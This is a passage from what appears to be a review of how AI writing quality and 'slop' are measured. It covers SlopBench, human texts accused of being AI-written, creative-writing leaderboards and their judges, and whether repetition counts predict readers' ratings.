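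Roongta and colleagues tested the ranking with 500 random sets of weights. Mistral Large had the highest score in 97% of them, Kimi K2.6 had the lowest in only 58%, and no set reproduced the full order. They also recalculated the ranks 500 times with random selections of the tasks, which produced the intervals in the table, and only Mistral Large kept a single rank.

DeepSeek V4 Pro's interval is wide largely because of three of its 1,120 replies. Its typical reply was well under the word limit, but these three each had more than 2,000 words for a task that asked for 25 to 70. They gave it the worst length score of any model, 19.2. If the software had capped the penalty for each reply, the score would have been 8.3.

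The type of writing matters as much as the weights. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the lowest score of all 18 models in workplace chat (13.5) and the second highest on social posts (40.4). The types aren't fully comparable, because the rhythm axis separates the models only in email. The human blog posts and tweets had no usable paragraph breaks, and the human chat messages varied so little in paragraph length that every model scored 0 on rhythm.

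Slashy's website publishes a different ranking of the same models, which gives 40% of the weight to visitors' votes and correlates at only 0.21 with the paper's ranking. The company has a commercial interest in the results because it sells an AI email program and chooses among these models to run it. Roongta and colleagues disclose this interest and have released the texts and the scoring code.

### Three checks on the ranking

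Visitors to an online arena cast the votes. They saw two texts for the same task, without the models' names, and picked the sloppier one or marked both. Elo ratings summarized the votes, and a higher rating meant cleaner writing. If the votes and the four axes measured the same thing, models with high slop scores would have low ratings, and the correlation between the two rankings would be close to −1. The correlation was −0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 0.41.

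An interval that wide is compatible with a moderate relationship in either direction, so the vote neither supports nor refutes the ranking. Roongta and colleagues simulated an arena in which all 18 models were equally sloppy, and 90% of ratings fell between 1424 and 1577 by chance. Fifteen of the 18 real ratings were in that range, about as many as one would expect if voters saw no difference between the models.

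More votes wouldn't fix this. Each vote in this arena can move an Elo rating by up to 32 points, no matter how many votes came before it, so the ratings never settle. A Bradley–Terry fit would become more precise with more votes, but 18 models would still be too few for a precise correlation. Roongta and colleagues estimate that they would need about 46 models to narrow the interval substantially.

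The second check used Pangram, a commercial AI detector, on 18 texts from six of the models. Pangram labeled every one 100% AI-generated. It was right each time, but identical scores can't be used to rank the texts by style.

The third check was MTLD, the length-corrected measure of vocabulary, on which every model scored higher than the matching human texts. Tweets and chat messages are very short, so differences in length could explain some of the gap there. Email is a fairer comparison. The models' emails scored between 107 and 150, while the human emails, from the Enron archives, averaged 101.5. Mistral Large scored near the middle of the models on vocabulary, although it began nearly all its answers to a task in the same way.

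These checks involve three separate concepts. Authorship is where a text came from, which detectors are meant to identify. Surface repetition can be counted by software. Perceived slop is a reader's judgment, and readers differ. *SlopBench* measures surface repetition, and nobody has yet shown that its ranking predicts perceived slop.

### Human writing accused of being AI

Readers mistake human texts for AI slop often enough for researchers to study it, so slop and AI authorship are not the same thing. Miklian and Katsos (2026), in *That's AI Slop, You Bot!*, analyzed 25 million comments posted on Reddit and the technology forum Hacker News between 2023 and 2026. Among accusations of AI use, the share with an insulting label rose more than tenfold on both sites, and "slop" made up 94% of the insults. Older words for fake comments, such as "shill", showed no such rise, so the trend wasn't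 just a general increase in suspicion.

They then compared comments that had drawn an accusation with similar ones that hadn't. The features that statistically separate AI text from human text did not predict which human comments drew accusations. A phrase list can therefore work well for identifying a model's writing without explaining why a reader calls something slop.

Miklian and Katsos interpret the accusations more as gatekeeping, a way to signal who belongs in a discussion, than as attempts to identify AI. That is plausible for online arguments, where calling someone a bot is an easy way to dismiss them. But the comparison shows only that the measured features don't explain the accusations. Readers could be reacting to something else in the writing, such as a lack of substance, which would also count as slop under the experts' definitions. It is also hard to be sure that a person wrote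 any given comment posted after ChatGPT appeared.

Two reviews discussed in *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) avoid that last problem. Dibia examined 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers, all nonfiction except for a few titles such as a coloring book. Of these reviews, 38 appeared to allege AI authorship, including one of a book from 2018 and one of a book from 2019. No chatbot could have written either book, so the reviewers must have been reacting to the quality of the writing. Complaints about shallow content and poor presentation were more common in reviews that alleged AI authorship than in other critical reviews.

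Formulaic genres may be especially vulnerable to these accusations. All six accusations in the computer security category concerned guides to certification exams, which follow a published list of exam topics and so tend to read alike whoever writes them. Other accusations had firmer evidence, such as an author who didn't seem to exist, so some may well have been correct.

In *Contextuality and Contradictions*, Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) studied what people look for by surveying 74 high school and college students in Vermont and collecting 11,882 tags that Wikipedia editors had placed on pages they suspected of containing AI text. About half the tags gave a reason. The two groups had nearly opposite complaints. Students objected to a neutral tone with no emotion or opinions, while editors objected to promotional language and writing that was "too enthusiastic".

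The students also contradicted each other. Some said that AI writing was flowery and others that it was plain, and they cited both errors and the absence of errors as evidence of AI. Morgenstern and colleagues argue that people are reacting to a mismatch between a text and its setting. For example, readers expect opinions from a friend but not from an encyclopedia. The students' frequent use of "too" and "overly" supports this, since these words imply a standard that depends on the occasion.

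People also learn what to look for by reading lists. Wikipedia has a guide to the signs of AI writing, based on features that editors have noticed. Editors who cited it gave a narrower range of reasons for tagging text as AI-written than those who didn't. By August 2026, a typical reason named two features, down from five in January, and many tags just linked to a noticeboard about AI text. But three editors placed most of the tags, so the figures partly reflect their habits, and the study didn't check whether the tagged text was actually AI-written.

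The defects that readers call slop can also help identify AI-written text when readers share a clear standard. *Science or Slop?* (2026) defines specific defects of scientific papers and finds that they identify AI-generated papers more accurately than the detectors it tested. Human-written papers with these defects also tended to get lower scores from human reviewers. Scientists broadly agree on what a paper should do, so its defects are easier to define than those of a short story.

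### Applying this to fiction

Neither the taxonomy nor *SlopBench* was tested on fiction, and Shaib and colleagues filtered creative writing out of some extra data they used to train the Qwen model. Some of their codes apply to fiction better than others. Tone and coherence matter in a story much as they do in an article, and the complaint about a missing point of view could describe a narrator with no personality. When Shaib and colleagues matched their codes to an existing list of faults in AI prose, they put clichés under tone and redundant explanation under density and repetition. Redundant explanation resembles the habit, reported in *StoryScope*, of explaining a story's theme to the reader.

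Factuality, as currently defined, doesn't suit fiction, because invented events aren't defects in a story. Density and relevance also need care, because a page about the weather can be padding in one story and create dread in another. Telling which requires judging the whole story, and the editors agreed least on judgments of that kind.

Parts of *SlopBench* carry over more easily. The opener axis needs only repeated answers to the same prompt, with no human texts for comparison, and would work equally well on titles or last lines. Claude Haiku 4.5, which called 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret", would score about 56 for titles. Paragraph rhythm could be measured against published stories, although stories with a lot of dialogue have different paragraphs from those without. Many of the listed constructions, such as "circle back" and formal sign-offs, belong to office email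 and would have to be removed.

The copy editors disagreed about which texts were slop, even with decades of experience, a shared guide and three rounds of discussion. Readers of fiction have no obvious reason to agree more. A study that asks three people whether a story is slop should therefore publish each person's answer, because reporting only the majority answer could hide most of what the study set out to measure.

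## Judged creative-writing leaderboards

A judged leaderboard ranks models by combining thousands of judgments about which text is better, so it doesn't need a definition of slop. The judges are language models for EQ-Bench Creative Writing and Lech Mazur's story benchmark, members of the public for Arena, and paid professional writers for Surge AI's Hemingway-bench.

### From stories to a rank

EQ-Bench Creative Writing collects 96 outputs from each model, three for each of 32 prompts, according to *Creative Writing v3ってなんだ?*, a Japanese guide that quotes the site's documentation. The prompts target things that models do badly, such as humor, romance, movement through physical space and unusual narrators. In the previous version, the best models' scores had bunched together and the judge could no longer tell those models apart.

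The judge, Claude Sonnet 4, first scores each of a model's pieces individually against a rubric to give the model a provisional rating. The judge then compares the pieces with those of similarly ranked models, picking a winner on each of nine criteria and marking the margin with one to five plus signs. Glicko, a variant of the Elo system, turns the results into a final rating, with wider margins counting for more.

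The software rescales the ratings so that DeepSeek-R1 always has 1500 points and a small Mistral model has 200. EVY, a company that sells a writing app, reported that Claude Opus 4.7 led in April 2026 with 2216 points, ahead of GPT-5.5 with 2024. A lead of 192 points would mean winning about 75% of comparisons on the usual Elo scale, but it could mean more or less here because the scale is fixed by two anchor models.

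The leaderboard has separate columns for each model's Slop-Score, repetition of words and phrases, and share of long words. The software cuts each output to 4,000 characters, or roughly 700 words, so that longer ones don't gain an advantage. The judge therefore never reads the ending of a longer story, even though endings are a known weakness of model fiction.

In Mazur's benchmark, every story must include ten elements, among them a character, an object, a setting, a motivation and a tone. According to Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing*, early versions averaged grades from 0 to 10, which depended partly on how well the story worked in each element. In later versions, language models compare two stories written for the same elements, and a Thurstone model converts these comparisons into ratings. This model is related to Bradley–Terry and assumes that a story's perceived quality varies along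 a bell curve.

Arena began as a university project called Chatbot Arena. Users send a prompt to two anonymous models and pick the answer they prefer (Willison, 2025, *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*). The creative-writing ranking uses only votes on creative prompts. By November 22, 2026, it had about 1.5 million of these votes, covering 425 models (Arena, 2026).

For Hemingway-bench, Surge AI had screenwriters, poets, copy editors and other experienced writers make more than 5,000 comparisons without knowing which model wrote what. They scored each response as a whole and on eight dimensions, including creativity, coherence and humor. The prompts include business documents and emails to landlords as well as stories, so the ranking doesn't measure fiction alone. Surge sells training data and practice environments to AI developers, so it gains commercially if they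 conclude that automatic judges can't replace human experts.

The table counts each model once, at its highest-ranked setting.

| Leaderboard | Judge | Date of ranking | First | Second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EQ-Bench Creative Writing (as reported by EVY) | Claude | April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
| Mazur's story benchmark | Several language models | April 2026 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
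| Arena, creative writing | Users | November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Argon |
| Hemingway-bench | Professional writers | Undated | Claude Fable 5 | Gemini 3.6 Flash |

The different leaders partly reflect different dates. Surge AI's *Hemingway-bench* lists 35 models, but not Claude Fable 5.2 or any version of Gemini 4.

Ratings also change when new models arrive. Twelve models appear both in that list and in an older one on Surge AI's *Leaderboards* page, and all twelve are rated 18 to 42 points lower in the newer list. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for instance, fell from 1093 to 1069. It probably fell because stronger competitors joined the pool, not because its writing got worse, though additional votes may explain part of the change.

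### One story, two verdicts

One of Surge's prompts asked for a short story about going from high school to college, in the style of the American novelist Rita Mae Brown. Kimi K2, a Chinese model then second on EQ-Bench, wrote "The First Heat", which has a metaphor in nearly every sentence. Its narrator leaves home for college in August, falls for her roommate and looks back on it years later.

Suppose a judge scores this story alone, giving it 8 out of 10 for character, 8 for originality, 9 for atmosphere, 8 for following the prompt and 3 for avoiding poetic overload. The average still looks respectable at 7.2 because the low score for overload is only one of five.

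Much the same thing happened in a real pairwise comparison. Surge ran EQ-Bench's judge on Kimi's story and one by Gemini 3 Flash. Kimi won seven of the nine criteria, with a total of 28 plus signs. Gemini won the other two, avoiding verbosity and avoiding poetic overload, with a total of 3. Surge suggests that the number of literary devices fooled the judge. But the judge did detect the overload, and the other criteria outweighed it, so the weighting may be partly at fault.

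Surge's experts unanimously preferred Gemini's story. One of them counted four metaphors in the first five sentences of Kimi's story and called some of its imagery nonsensical. The expert also objected that Kimi's story isn't really about starting college, because it ends years later.

The complaint about metaphors is easy to confirm, but the other is more debatable because most of the story takes place during the narrator's first semester. Gemini's story is formulaic in a different way. Most of its paragraphs end on a neat line, such as "Responsibility is freedom wearing sensible shoes," and the last one explains what the narrator has learned. Russell and colleagues found such explanations more often in model stories than in human ones. A reader tired of that habit might reasonably vote for Kimi.

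This is one example, chosen by a company criticizing a rival leaderboard. Surge also reports that EQ-Bench's judge agreed with expert writers "as little as 43% of the time", which is worse than a coin toss. Surge does not report the number of comparisons or the higher figures that "as little as" implies.

Surge also used the judge on writing it wasn't designed for. In another example, a user wants to break up with a partner by text. The judge preferred a response with headings and a numbered list of reasons, which is absurd in a text message, and gave it four plus signs for "world and atmosphere". The verdict is bad, but the criterion makes little sense for a text message. Surge names Claude 3.7 as the judge, while the Japanese guide names Claude Sonnet 4, so the 43% may not apply to the current setup. A fairer test would use only fiction, with the current judge, and publish every verdict.

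### Twenty copies of a good story

Suppose Model A writes the same story about Elias and a storm twenty times in slightly different words, and each version scores 8 out of 10. Model B writes twenty different stories that average 7.5. Model A ranks higher because the judge scores each story without seeing the others.

Pairwise votes don't detect the repetition either. If the Elias story beats a typical competitor 60% of the time, twenty copies of it will also win about 60% of the time. Gwern makes the general point in an essay on diversity benchmarks, and adds that many users liked Claude 3 best even though it didn't always top the benchmarks for creative tasks. Readers who use a model every day notice repetition that these benchmarks don't measure.

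EQ-Bench already collects three outputs for every prompt, so it could penalize repeated stories by adopting NoveltyBench's rule that a repeated answer scores zero. Three copies of a story scored 8 would then average 2.7, while three different stories each scored 7.5 would still average 7.5. The existing repetition column counts only words and phrases, so it would miss the same story retold in different words.

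Mazur's benchmark makes repetition less likely because a model that has to use ten given elements has less freedom to fall back on its usual story. In the study of character names, near-duplicate stories became much more common without the required objects. Required elements make the comparison of craft fairer, but the results don't show what a model does when a user just asks for a story.

Human judges may do somewhat better because they remember what they have read. One of Surge's experts compared two stories about a man who helps an elderly neighbor look for a cat that may not exist. The expert preferred Claude Opus 4.5's version and called Gemini 3 Flash's generic, partly because it used tropes such as the timid ginger cat.

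Yet the two stories have a lot in common. In both, the neighbor wears a cardigan, the missing cat is orange, and the man searches under hydrangeas and notices that there are no food bowls and no scratches on the screen door. The prompt accounts for some of this, since the man has to find signs that there is no cat, but it doesn't mention cardigans, hydrangeas or the cat's color. The vote recorded only that Claude won, so a leaderboard based on such votes can show steady progress while the leading models' stories become more alike.

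### Testing language models as judges

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models predict which stories people like. It used pairs of human-written stories that responded to the same prompt on Reddit's writing-prompts forum, and treated the one with more upvotes as better.

Raw upvotes would be a poor measure of quality, so they filtered the pairs. They kept only pairs in which both stories had at least 10 upvotes and the counts differed by at least 25%. The winner also had to be the later post, so that it hadn't had more time to collect votes. In 65% of the remaining pairs the winner was the longer story, so a judge could do well just by choosing the longer one. They removed pairs until longer and shorter winners were balanced, which left 2,480 pairs for testing and 43,827 for training.

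Each off-the-shelf judge saw every test pair in both orders, because judges can favor whichever story comes first. The best model that Fein and colleagues trained themselves scored each story separately, so order couldn't affect it. These are some of the results:

| Judge | Agreement with upvotes |
|---|---|
| Llama 8B, trained on LitBench | 78% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71% |
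| GPT-4.1 | 70% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, without the training | 58% |

The best off-the-shelf judge scored 73%, compared with 50% for a coin toss, so it captured a good deal of what these readers liked. LitBench doesn't include a human score on the same pairs, so it's hard to say how good 73% is. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that upvotes also reflect humor, timing and an author's reputation. They read 50 of the pairs and found that the winners often had a surprising twist or a good joke. A judge that preferred quiet, serious fiction would score lower on this test, even if it judged literature just as well.

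One type of judge, trained only to name the better story, did almost as well as the best model in the table. When Fein and colleagues also trained it to write out its reasoning first, using explanations written by GPT-4.1, its accuracy fell to 72%. A detailed critique from a judge is therefore weak evidence that its verdict is right.

Fein and colleagues then applied the best of their trained judges to new stories by GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. They generated 64 stories for each of 40 prompts and had the judge pick the best and worst for each prompt. Between 10 and 13 people compared each pair, and they chose the judge's favorite only 56.4% of the time. Fein and colleagues present this as validation, but the margin is small for a comparison between the best and worst of 64 stories.

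One explanation is homogenization. If the 64 stories for a prompt were nearly the same, even a perfect judge couldn't pick one that was much better than the rest. Measuring embedding distances within each set of 64 would help test this, because if this is the cause, people should agree with the judge more often where the stories differ more. The other explanation is that the judge learned what Reddit users like about human stories but couldn't apply it to model stories.

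The second explanation has some support. The trained judge did little better than chance on four of five other writing benchmarks, which mostly contain model-written text. It was right 53.75% of the time on one of those four, which consists of Arena votes, and scored 67% on the fifth. A judge can therefore predict one audience's preferences fairly well but do little better than chance on another's.

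People's scores for individual texts are even harder to predict. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (Lu, Liu and colleagues) reports a correlation of 0.159 between human and model scores, which means the model scores account for only about 2.5% of the variation in human scores.

The judges that Fein and colleagues tested date from 2024 and 2025. Stronger models may agree with readers more often, but they aren't necessarily fairer. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured self-preference, a judge's tendency to favor its own output, in 20 language models. More capable models were often no less biased, and sometimes more so. Having judges evaluate several dimensions separately reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

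EQ-Bench doesn't correct for self-preference, so a Claude model's lead in a ranking judged by Claude is somewhat suspect. But Claude models also lead both rankings with human judges, so self-preference probably doesn't explain the whole lead. Rejudging the same stories with models from several other companies would show how much of it depends on the judge.

### Why an unreliable judge can still be useful

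A judge that is often wrong about single stories can still rank models correctly. Suppose that Model A's story is really the better one in 60% of its matches with Model B, and that the judge is right 73% of the time, with errors that fall at random. The judge will pick Model A in

0.60 × 0.73 + 0.40 × 0.27 = 54.6%

of matches. The errors shrink Model A's lead but don't reverse it. With 96 matches, Model A would come out ahead about 82% of the time, and with 1,000 matches more than 99% of the time.

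Language models can supply that many judgments cheaply. A full EQ-Bench evaluation costs about $10 per model, according to the Japanese guide. The judge also applies the same instructions to every story, whereas Surge's writers and Arena's voters change over time. EQ-Bench's 2024 page *Emotional Intelligence Benchmark for LLMs* describes choosing between two outputs as easier for a model than scoring each one on a long list of criteria.

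Judges also recover some expert preferences, as GPT-5 did to a degree in the comparisons that Saakyan and colleagues used.

This argument assumes that errors cancel out, but systematic errors don't. If a judge always overrates dense metaphor, running 1,000 matches will only narrow the error bars on a ranking that favors the most ornate model. A developer that trains a model to score well with that judge will get even more metaphors. Small error bars on a leaderboard with an automatic judge show that the judge is consistent, and they would be just as small if it were consistently wrong.

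### Problems with crowd votes

Arena's voters are the kind of people who use chatbots, which is an advantage over any automatic judge. Surge objects that they often spend only seconds on each comparison and reward prose that makes a strong first impression. As an example of what hurried voters miss, it mentions stories in which a character sits down in a diner booth and later falls out of a chair. The objection is plausible, but Surge provides no data on how long voters spend reading.

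The differences at the top are also tiny. In November, the four leading models had 1525, 1521, 1518 and 1518 points. With a 7-point lead, the first model would beat the fourth only about 51% of the time. In Arena's creative-writing ranking from March 3, 2026, the top model had 1487 points, plus or minus 18, from 1,144 votes, and its true rank could have been anywhere from first to eighth. New models often have few votes, so a claim to be "number one in creative writing" can be unreliable around a model's release, when companies most want to make it.

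Selective submission makes the problem worse. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper by researchers at Cohere Labs, AI2, Princeton, Stanford and elsewhere, reported that some companies could test models privately on Arena and withdraw scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 versions privately before it released Llama 4.

A margin of plus or minus 18 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 9. If a company tests 27 equally good versions, the luckiest will typically score about two standard deviations, or 18 points, too high. In the November ranking, 18 extra points would lift the fifth-placed model to second. New votes after release would gradually remove this luck. But testing 27 versions also helps a company find the one that best suits Arena's voters, and new votes wouldn't remove that advantage.

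A single ranking can hide differences in taste, however many votes it collects. Suppose that 60% of voters always prefer ornate stories and 40% always prefer plain ones. An ornate model will beat a plain one in 60% of votes and lead it by about 70 points. It would have the same lead if every voter chose it 60% of the time, but in the first case the higher-ranked model is always the wrong choice for the 40% who prefer plain stories. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single Bradley–Terry ranking can systematically misrepresent users in this way, and studies leaderboards that account for groups with different preferences.

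Arena separates votes by type of task, and this affects the rankings. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 was first for creative writing but eighth for all text, where Gemini 4 Carbon led. The creative-writing ranking still combines votes from people who want comic verse and people who want literary fiction.

### The same models in a different order

Mazur's benchmark and Hemingway-bench rank some models very differently. In April 2026, Mazur's language-model judges ranked GPT-5.4 first out of 23 entries and Gemini 3.1 Pro fifteenth. On Hemingway-bench, Surge's writers ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro third out of 35 and GPT-5.4 joint twenty-sixth.

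Eight models appear in both rankings, and the correlation between the two orders is only 0.12. This estimate is very uncertain with so few models, and the two models mentioned above account for most of the disagreement. In both rankings, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 are near the top of the eight and Grok 4.1 Fast is last.

The type of judge is an obvious possible explanation for the different rankings, but the tasks differ too. Mazur's models wrote short fiction around ten required elements, which rewards careful planning, while Surge's also wrote emails and speeches. GPT-5.4 also ran at its highest reasoning level for Mazur and at the default for Surge, although it still came second for Mazur at a medium level. Having professional writers judge a few hundred of Mazur's existing pairs would separate these explanations. If the writers also preferred GPT-5.4's stories, the tasks would be the main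 cause, and if they preferred Gemini's, the judges would be.

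## Whether less repetition means better writing

When professional writers and language-model judges disagree about which stories are better, a count of repetition has an obvious appeal, because anyone who runs the software gets the same answer. Treating that count as a measure of quality takes an argument, which usually goes like this:

1. Formulaic writing is worse than other writing.
2. The measures detect formulaic writing.
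3. So a text with a better score is better written.

Even if formulaic writing were always worse and the measures always detected it, less repetition would mean better writing only when the texts were otherwise equal. For example, a revision that removes a story's clichés can also ruin its plot.

### Repetition that works

*A Tale of Two Cities* opens with ten consecutive clauses that begin "it was the". They contain 60 words, of which only 20 are different, so distinct-1 is 0.33. Eight of the ten also share the same sequence of parts of speech. The paraphrase "Those years were splendid and also terrible, wise yet foolish, devout but skeptical" has 13 words, all different, while Dickens's first 13 include only 7 different ones. The paraphrase scores better but is much duller. Dickens's repetition lets the reader hear every reversal, such as "wisdom" giving way to "foolishness", because so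 little else changes from one clause to the next.

Refrains work in a similar way. The last 11 of the 18 stanzas of Poe's "The Raven" end with "nevermore". The narrator first takes the word for the bird's name, and later for the answer when he asks whether he will ever hold the dead Lenore again. Some forms require repetition. A villanelle has 19 lines, and two of them must each appear four times, so no villanelle can score high on a count of different four-word sequences.

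Genre conventions make plots repetitive. Most detective novels have a body, several suspects and an explanation at the end, so they would score high on a measure of plot similarity. Readers rely on these conventions, because a solution can surprise them only if they know what kind to expect. A mystery in which nobody solves the crime would be more unusual, but many readers would feel cheated.

Trained writers don't treat repetition as a fault in itself either. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, quote one who liked the punch of the anaphora in a language model's imitation of the novelist Marilynne Robinson. Anaphora is the device of starting successive clauses the same way, and the run of clauses the writer praised begins "The wind was dying, the sun was sinking". Writers in the study did criticize repetition elsewhere.

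So the claim that formulaic writing is worse is too broad. Habitual repetition that adds nothing to the passage probably does make writing worse, but the counts can't distinguish it from purposeful repetition like that in Beckett's *Lessness*.

### Repetition that the counts miss

The measures detect repeated words, phrases and grammar, but readers also object to repeated meaning. In one imitation that GPT-4o wrote for the same research, a man comes out to everyone he knows by email, expects a catastrophe and gets mild approval. The passage ends by comparing his experience to a hero's journey with "no villain, no fight". Two of the three trained writers who judged it complained that this ending only restated what they had just read. Russell and colleagues found similar explanations of the theme in most model stories. Because the restatement uses new words, it would raise the passage's distinct-n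 score.

A text can also score well on several of the measures because it is short or makes no sense, rather than because the writing is fresh. The writers recruited by Saakyan and colleagues rejected about 91% of the expressions that scored highest for n-gram novelty.

### Ten poor stories or ten similar good ones

Suppose Model P writes ten stories with different plots, and a reader rates each one 4 out of 10. Model Q writes ten near-copies of a story that the reader rates 8. Q will have the higher average quality rating, even though P will score higher on any good measure of diversity.

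Q is the better choice for someone who wants one story, or only the best story in a batch. For someone who reads all ten stories and gets nothing from a repeat, P is worth 40 points in total and Q is worth 8, with P moving ahead at the third story. But these totals assume that two mediocre stories are worth as much as one good one, and many readers would disagree.

If ten people each ask Q for a story, each gets a good one and can't tell that the others got the same one. The loss of variety becomes apparent when someone reads the stories together, as a magazine editor would after receiving forty submissions about the same lighthouse. Doshi and Hauser found this pattern in stories that people wrote with AI help.

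However, repetition across a collection can also affect a single reader, who remembers earlier stories. A sentence about Elias lighting the lamp may charm someone new to chatbot fiction but make someone who has read a lot of it groan. Because staleness depends partly on what the reader has read before, no measure of the text alone can fully capture it. Ratings of single stories by people who rarely read model fiction will also understate the harm from repetition.

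### Comparing the scores with readers' ratings

Tutone and colleagues tested whether common automatic scores predict what readers think of a story. Their 115 volunteers rated 100 Reddit stories and 100 stories by five models from 1 to 5 on creativity and ten related qualities, without knowing who had written them. The researchers compared the ratings with seven automatic scores using Spearman's correlation, which is calculated from the stories' ranks instead of their raw scores.

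Most of the correlations were between −0.2 and 0.2. Stories with a more varied vocabulary, measured by expectation-adjusted distinct (EAD), tended to get slightly lower ratings for surprise, originality and value, but these results weren't statistically significant. Stories whose sentences differed more from each other in meaning also tended to get lower ratings. Stories with higher perplexity, meaning they were harder for a language model to predict, tended to get lower ratings too. The correlation between perplexity and how well readers thought the story achieved its aims was −0.23.

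The strongest positive correlation was 0.29, between repetitive grammar and elaboration, the richness of a story's detail. The researchers measured repetitive grammar by compressing each story's sequence of parts of speech. They suggest that descriptive writing often uses parallel sentences. This is plausible, but length could also explain the correlation, because longer texts usually compress better and have a lower EAD, and readers may find longer stories more detailed. The models had to write between 200 and 500 words, while the Reddit writers had no limit. Among the human stories, however, those with more repeated grammatical templates tended to get slightly lower ratings for novelty and creativity.

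Each story had only 2.21 ratings on average, which weakens any measured correlation. If two readers' ratings of the same story correlate at 0.3, an average of 2.2 ratings would correlate at about 0.70 with the average of a very large group. A score whose true correlation with readers' opinions is 0.3 would then show a correlation of only 0.21. Under the same assumption, correcting for this would raise the Creativity Index's correlation with creativity only from 0.07 to 0.10, so the small number of ratings can't explain all of the failure.

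Translation is another source of noise. The volunteers included 105 native Italian speakers, and every story was available in both Italian and English. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories, so anyone who read those in Italian was judging Gemini's wording, which would hide any effect of the human writers' phrasing.

The scores also measured variety only within single stories. The study is therefore fairly good evidence against using them to rank individual stories by creativity, but it can't show how readers respond to a model that tells the same story twenty times. The crowd votes collected for *SlopBench* also had almost no relation to its scores, and they don't show how readers respond to that kind of repetition either.

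### A judge that liked every model story

Tutone and colleagues also had Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, rate the stories on the same qualities. The table shows some of the average ratings.

| Quality | Readers, human stories | Readers, model stories | Llama, human stories | Llama, model stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
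| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |

Readers rated the two groups about equally on most qualities, but rated the models' stories significantly higher on elaboration and authenticity. Llama rated the models' stories significantly higher on all 11 qualities. It gave all of them the top score for creativity, so its creativity scores can't distinguish between them.

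The researchers call this self-preference, but none of the five models that wrote the stories was a Llama, so it looks more like a preference for model writing in general. Llama also gave higher originality scores to stories it could predict more easily, although predictability is nearly the opposite of originality. This may be partly because the models' stories were both easier for it to predict and almost certain to get full marks.

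Llama didn't do much better on the human stories alone. The rank correlation between its scores and the readers' was 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. These results come from a single model released in 2024, so a stronger model might agree with readers more.

### Trained writers change their minds

The strongest evidence that surface habits matter comes from experiments in which models imitated famous authors. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading US master of fine arts (MFA) programs in creative writing. The writers produced excerpts of up to 450 words imitating 50 authors, including Margaret Atwood and Junot Díaz. For each excerpt, they received 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed summary of the scene to write.

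GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions. The trained writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared pairs of excerpts, one by a person and one by a model, without knowing which was which. No writer judged their own work. Readers chose either the better-written excerpt or the one closer to the author's style.

The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o, or trained it further, on the complete works of 30 living authors, making a separate version for each author. GPT-4o described the content of short passages from the books, and each new version learned to turn the descriptions back into the author's prose. The training data left out the passage that the writers had to imitate.

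The table shows how often readers chose the model's excerpt. The figures for prompted models are averages across the three.

| Readers and question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, quality | 27% | 58% |
| Trained writers, style | 29% | 74% |
| General readers, quality | 57% | 70% |
| General readers, style | 51% | 80% |

The fairest comparison for quality is between GPT-4o with prompting alone and GPT-4o after fine-tuning. Trained writers preferred its excerpts to human ones 19% of the time when it was only prompted and 58% after fine-tuning.

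Chakrabarty and colleagues report odds ratios, which make the preferences look larger than they are. Each ratio is the odds of choosing the model's excerpt divided by the odds of choosing the human one. When readers must choose one of the two, the ratio is the square of the ordinary odds. A 74% preference means odds of nearly 3 to 1, but the reported odds ratio is 8.16.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon report that experts preferred human writing in 82.7% of the comparisons with prompted models, and preferred fine-tuned AI writing in 62% of the later comparisons. These figures come from the same 28 writers and apparently the same judgments, so they don't independently confirm the result. They look more decisive because they are based on the majority preference of three readers. If each reader independently prefers the human excerpt 73% of the time, the majority of three will prefer it about 82% of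 the time.

The reversal is large, but it depends on only 30 excerpts from fine-tuned models, each compared with three human ones. Before judging, GPT-4o corrected grammar, awkward phrasing and inconsistencies in the fine-tuned models' excerpts, and the researchers regenerated any that left out required content. The human writers had no time limit, but there is no sign that anyone edited their work in the same way. The prompted models date from 2024, so the results for them may not apply to current models.

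### Were clichés the cause?

Fine-tuning removed clichés, but it also changed nearly everything else about the prose. Removing the clichés alone would not have produced the same writing. In one imitation of the novelist Tony Tulathimutte, the prompted GPT-4o compared a character's life to an overcooked noodle. The fine-tuned version had crude jokes, internet slang and a narrator with a distinct personality. All three trained writers who judged that version preferred it to the human excerpt, and two praised its narrative voice.

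Chakrabarty and colleagues did measure clichés. Claude Opus 4.1 listed the possible clichés in each excerpt, and two of the researchers separately marked the ones they considered genuine. Only phrases that both accepted counted. The formula was

cliché density = words in clichés / total words × 100.

A 400-word excerpt with 20 words of cliché would score 5.

They then used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the statistical link between two variables runs through a third. With prompted models, trained writers were less likely to choose an excerpt that the AI detector Pangram rated as more likely to be machine-written. Cliché density accounted for 16.4% of that link. With fine-tuned models, it accounted for 1.3%, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Three features together, including clichés, accounted for 25.4% of the link with prompted models, leaving about three quarters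 unexplained.

According to the paper's abstract, preferences reversed because fine-tuning eliminated detectable quirks such as clichés. The analysis can't establish this cause, because nobody changed the number of clichés in an excerpt while keeping the rest the same. Excerpts with more clichés may also have had flatter characters or more explanation.

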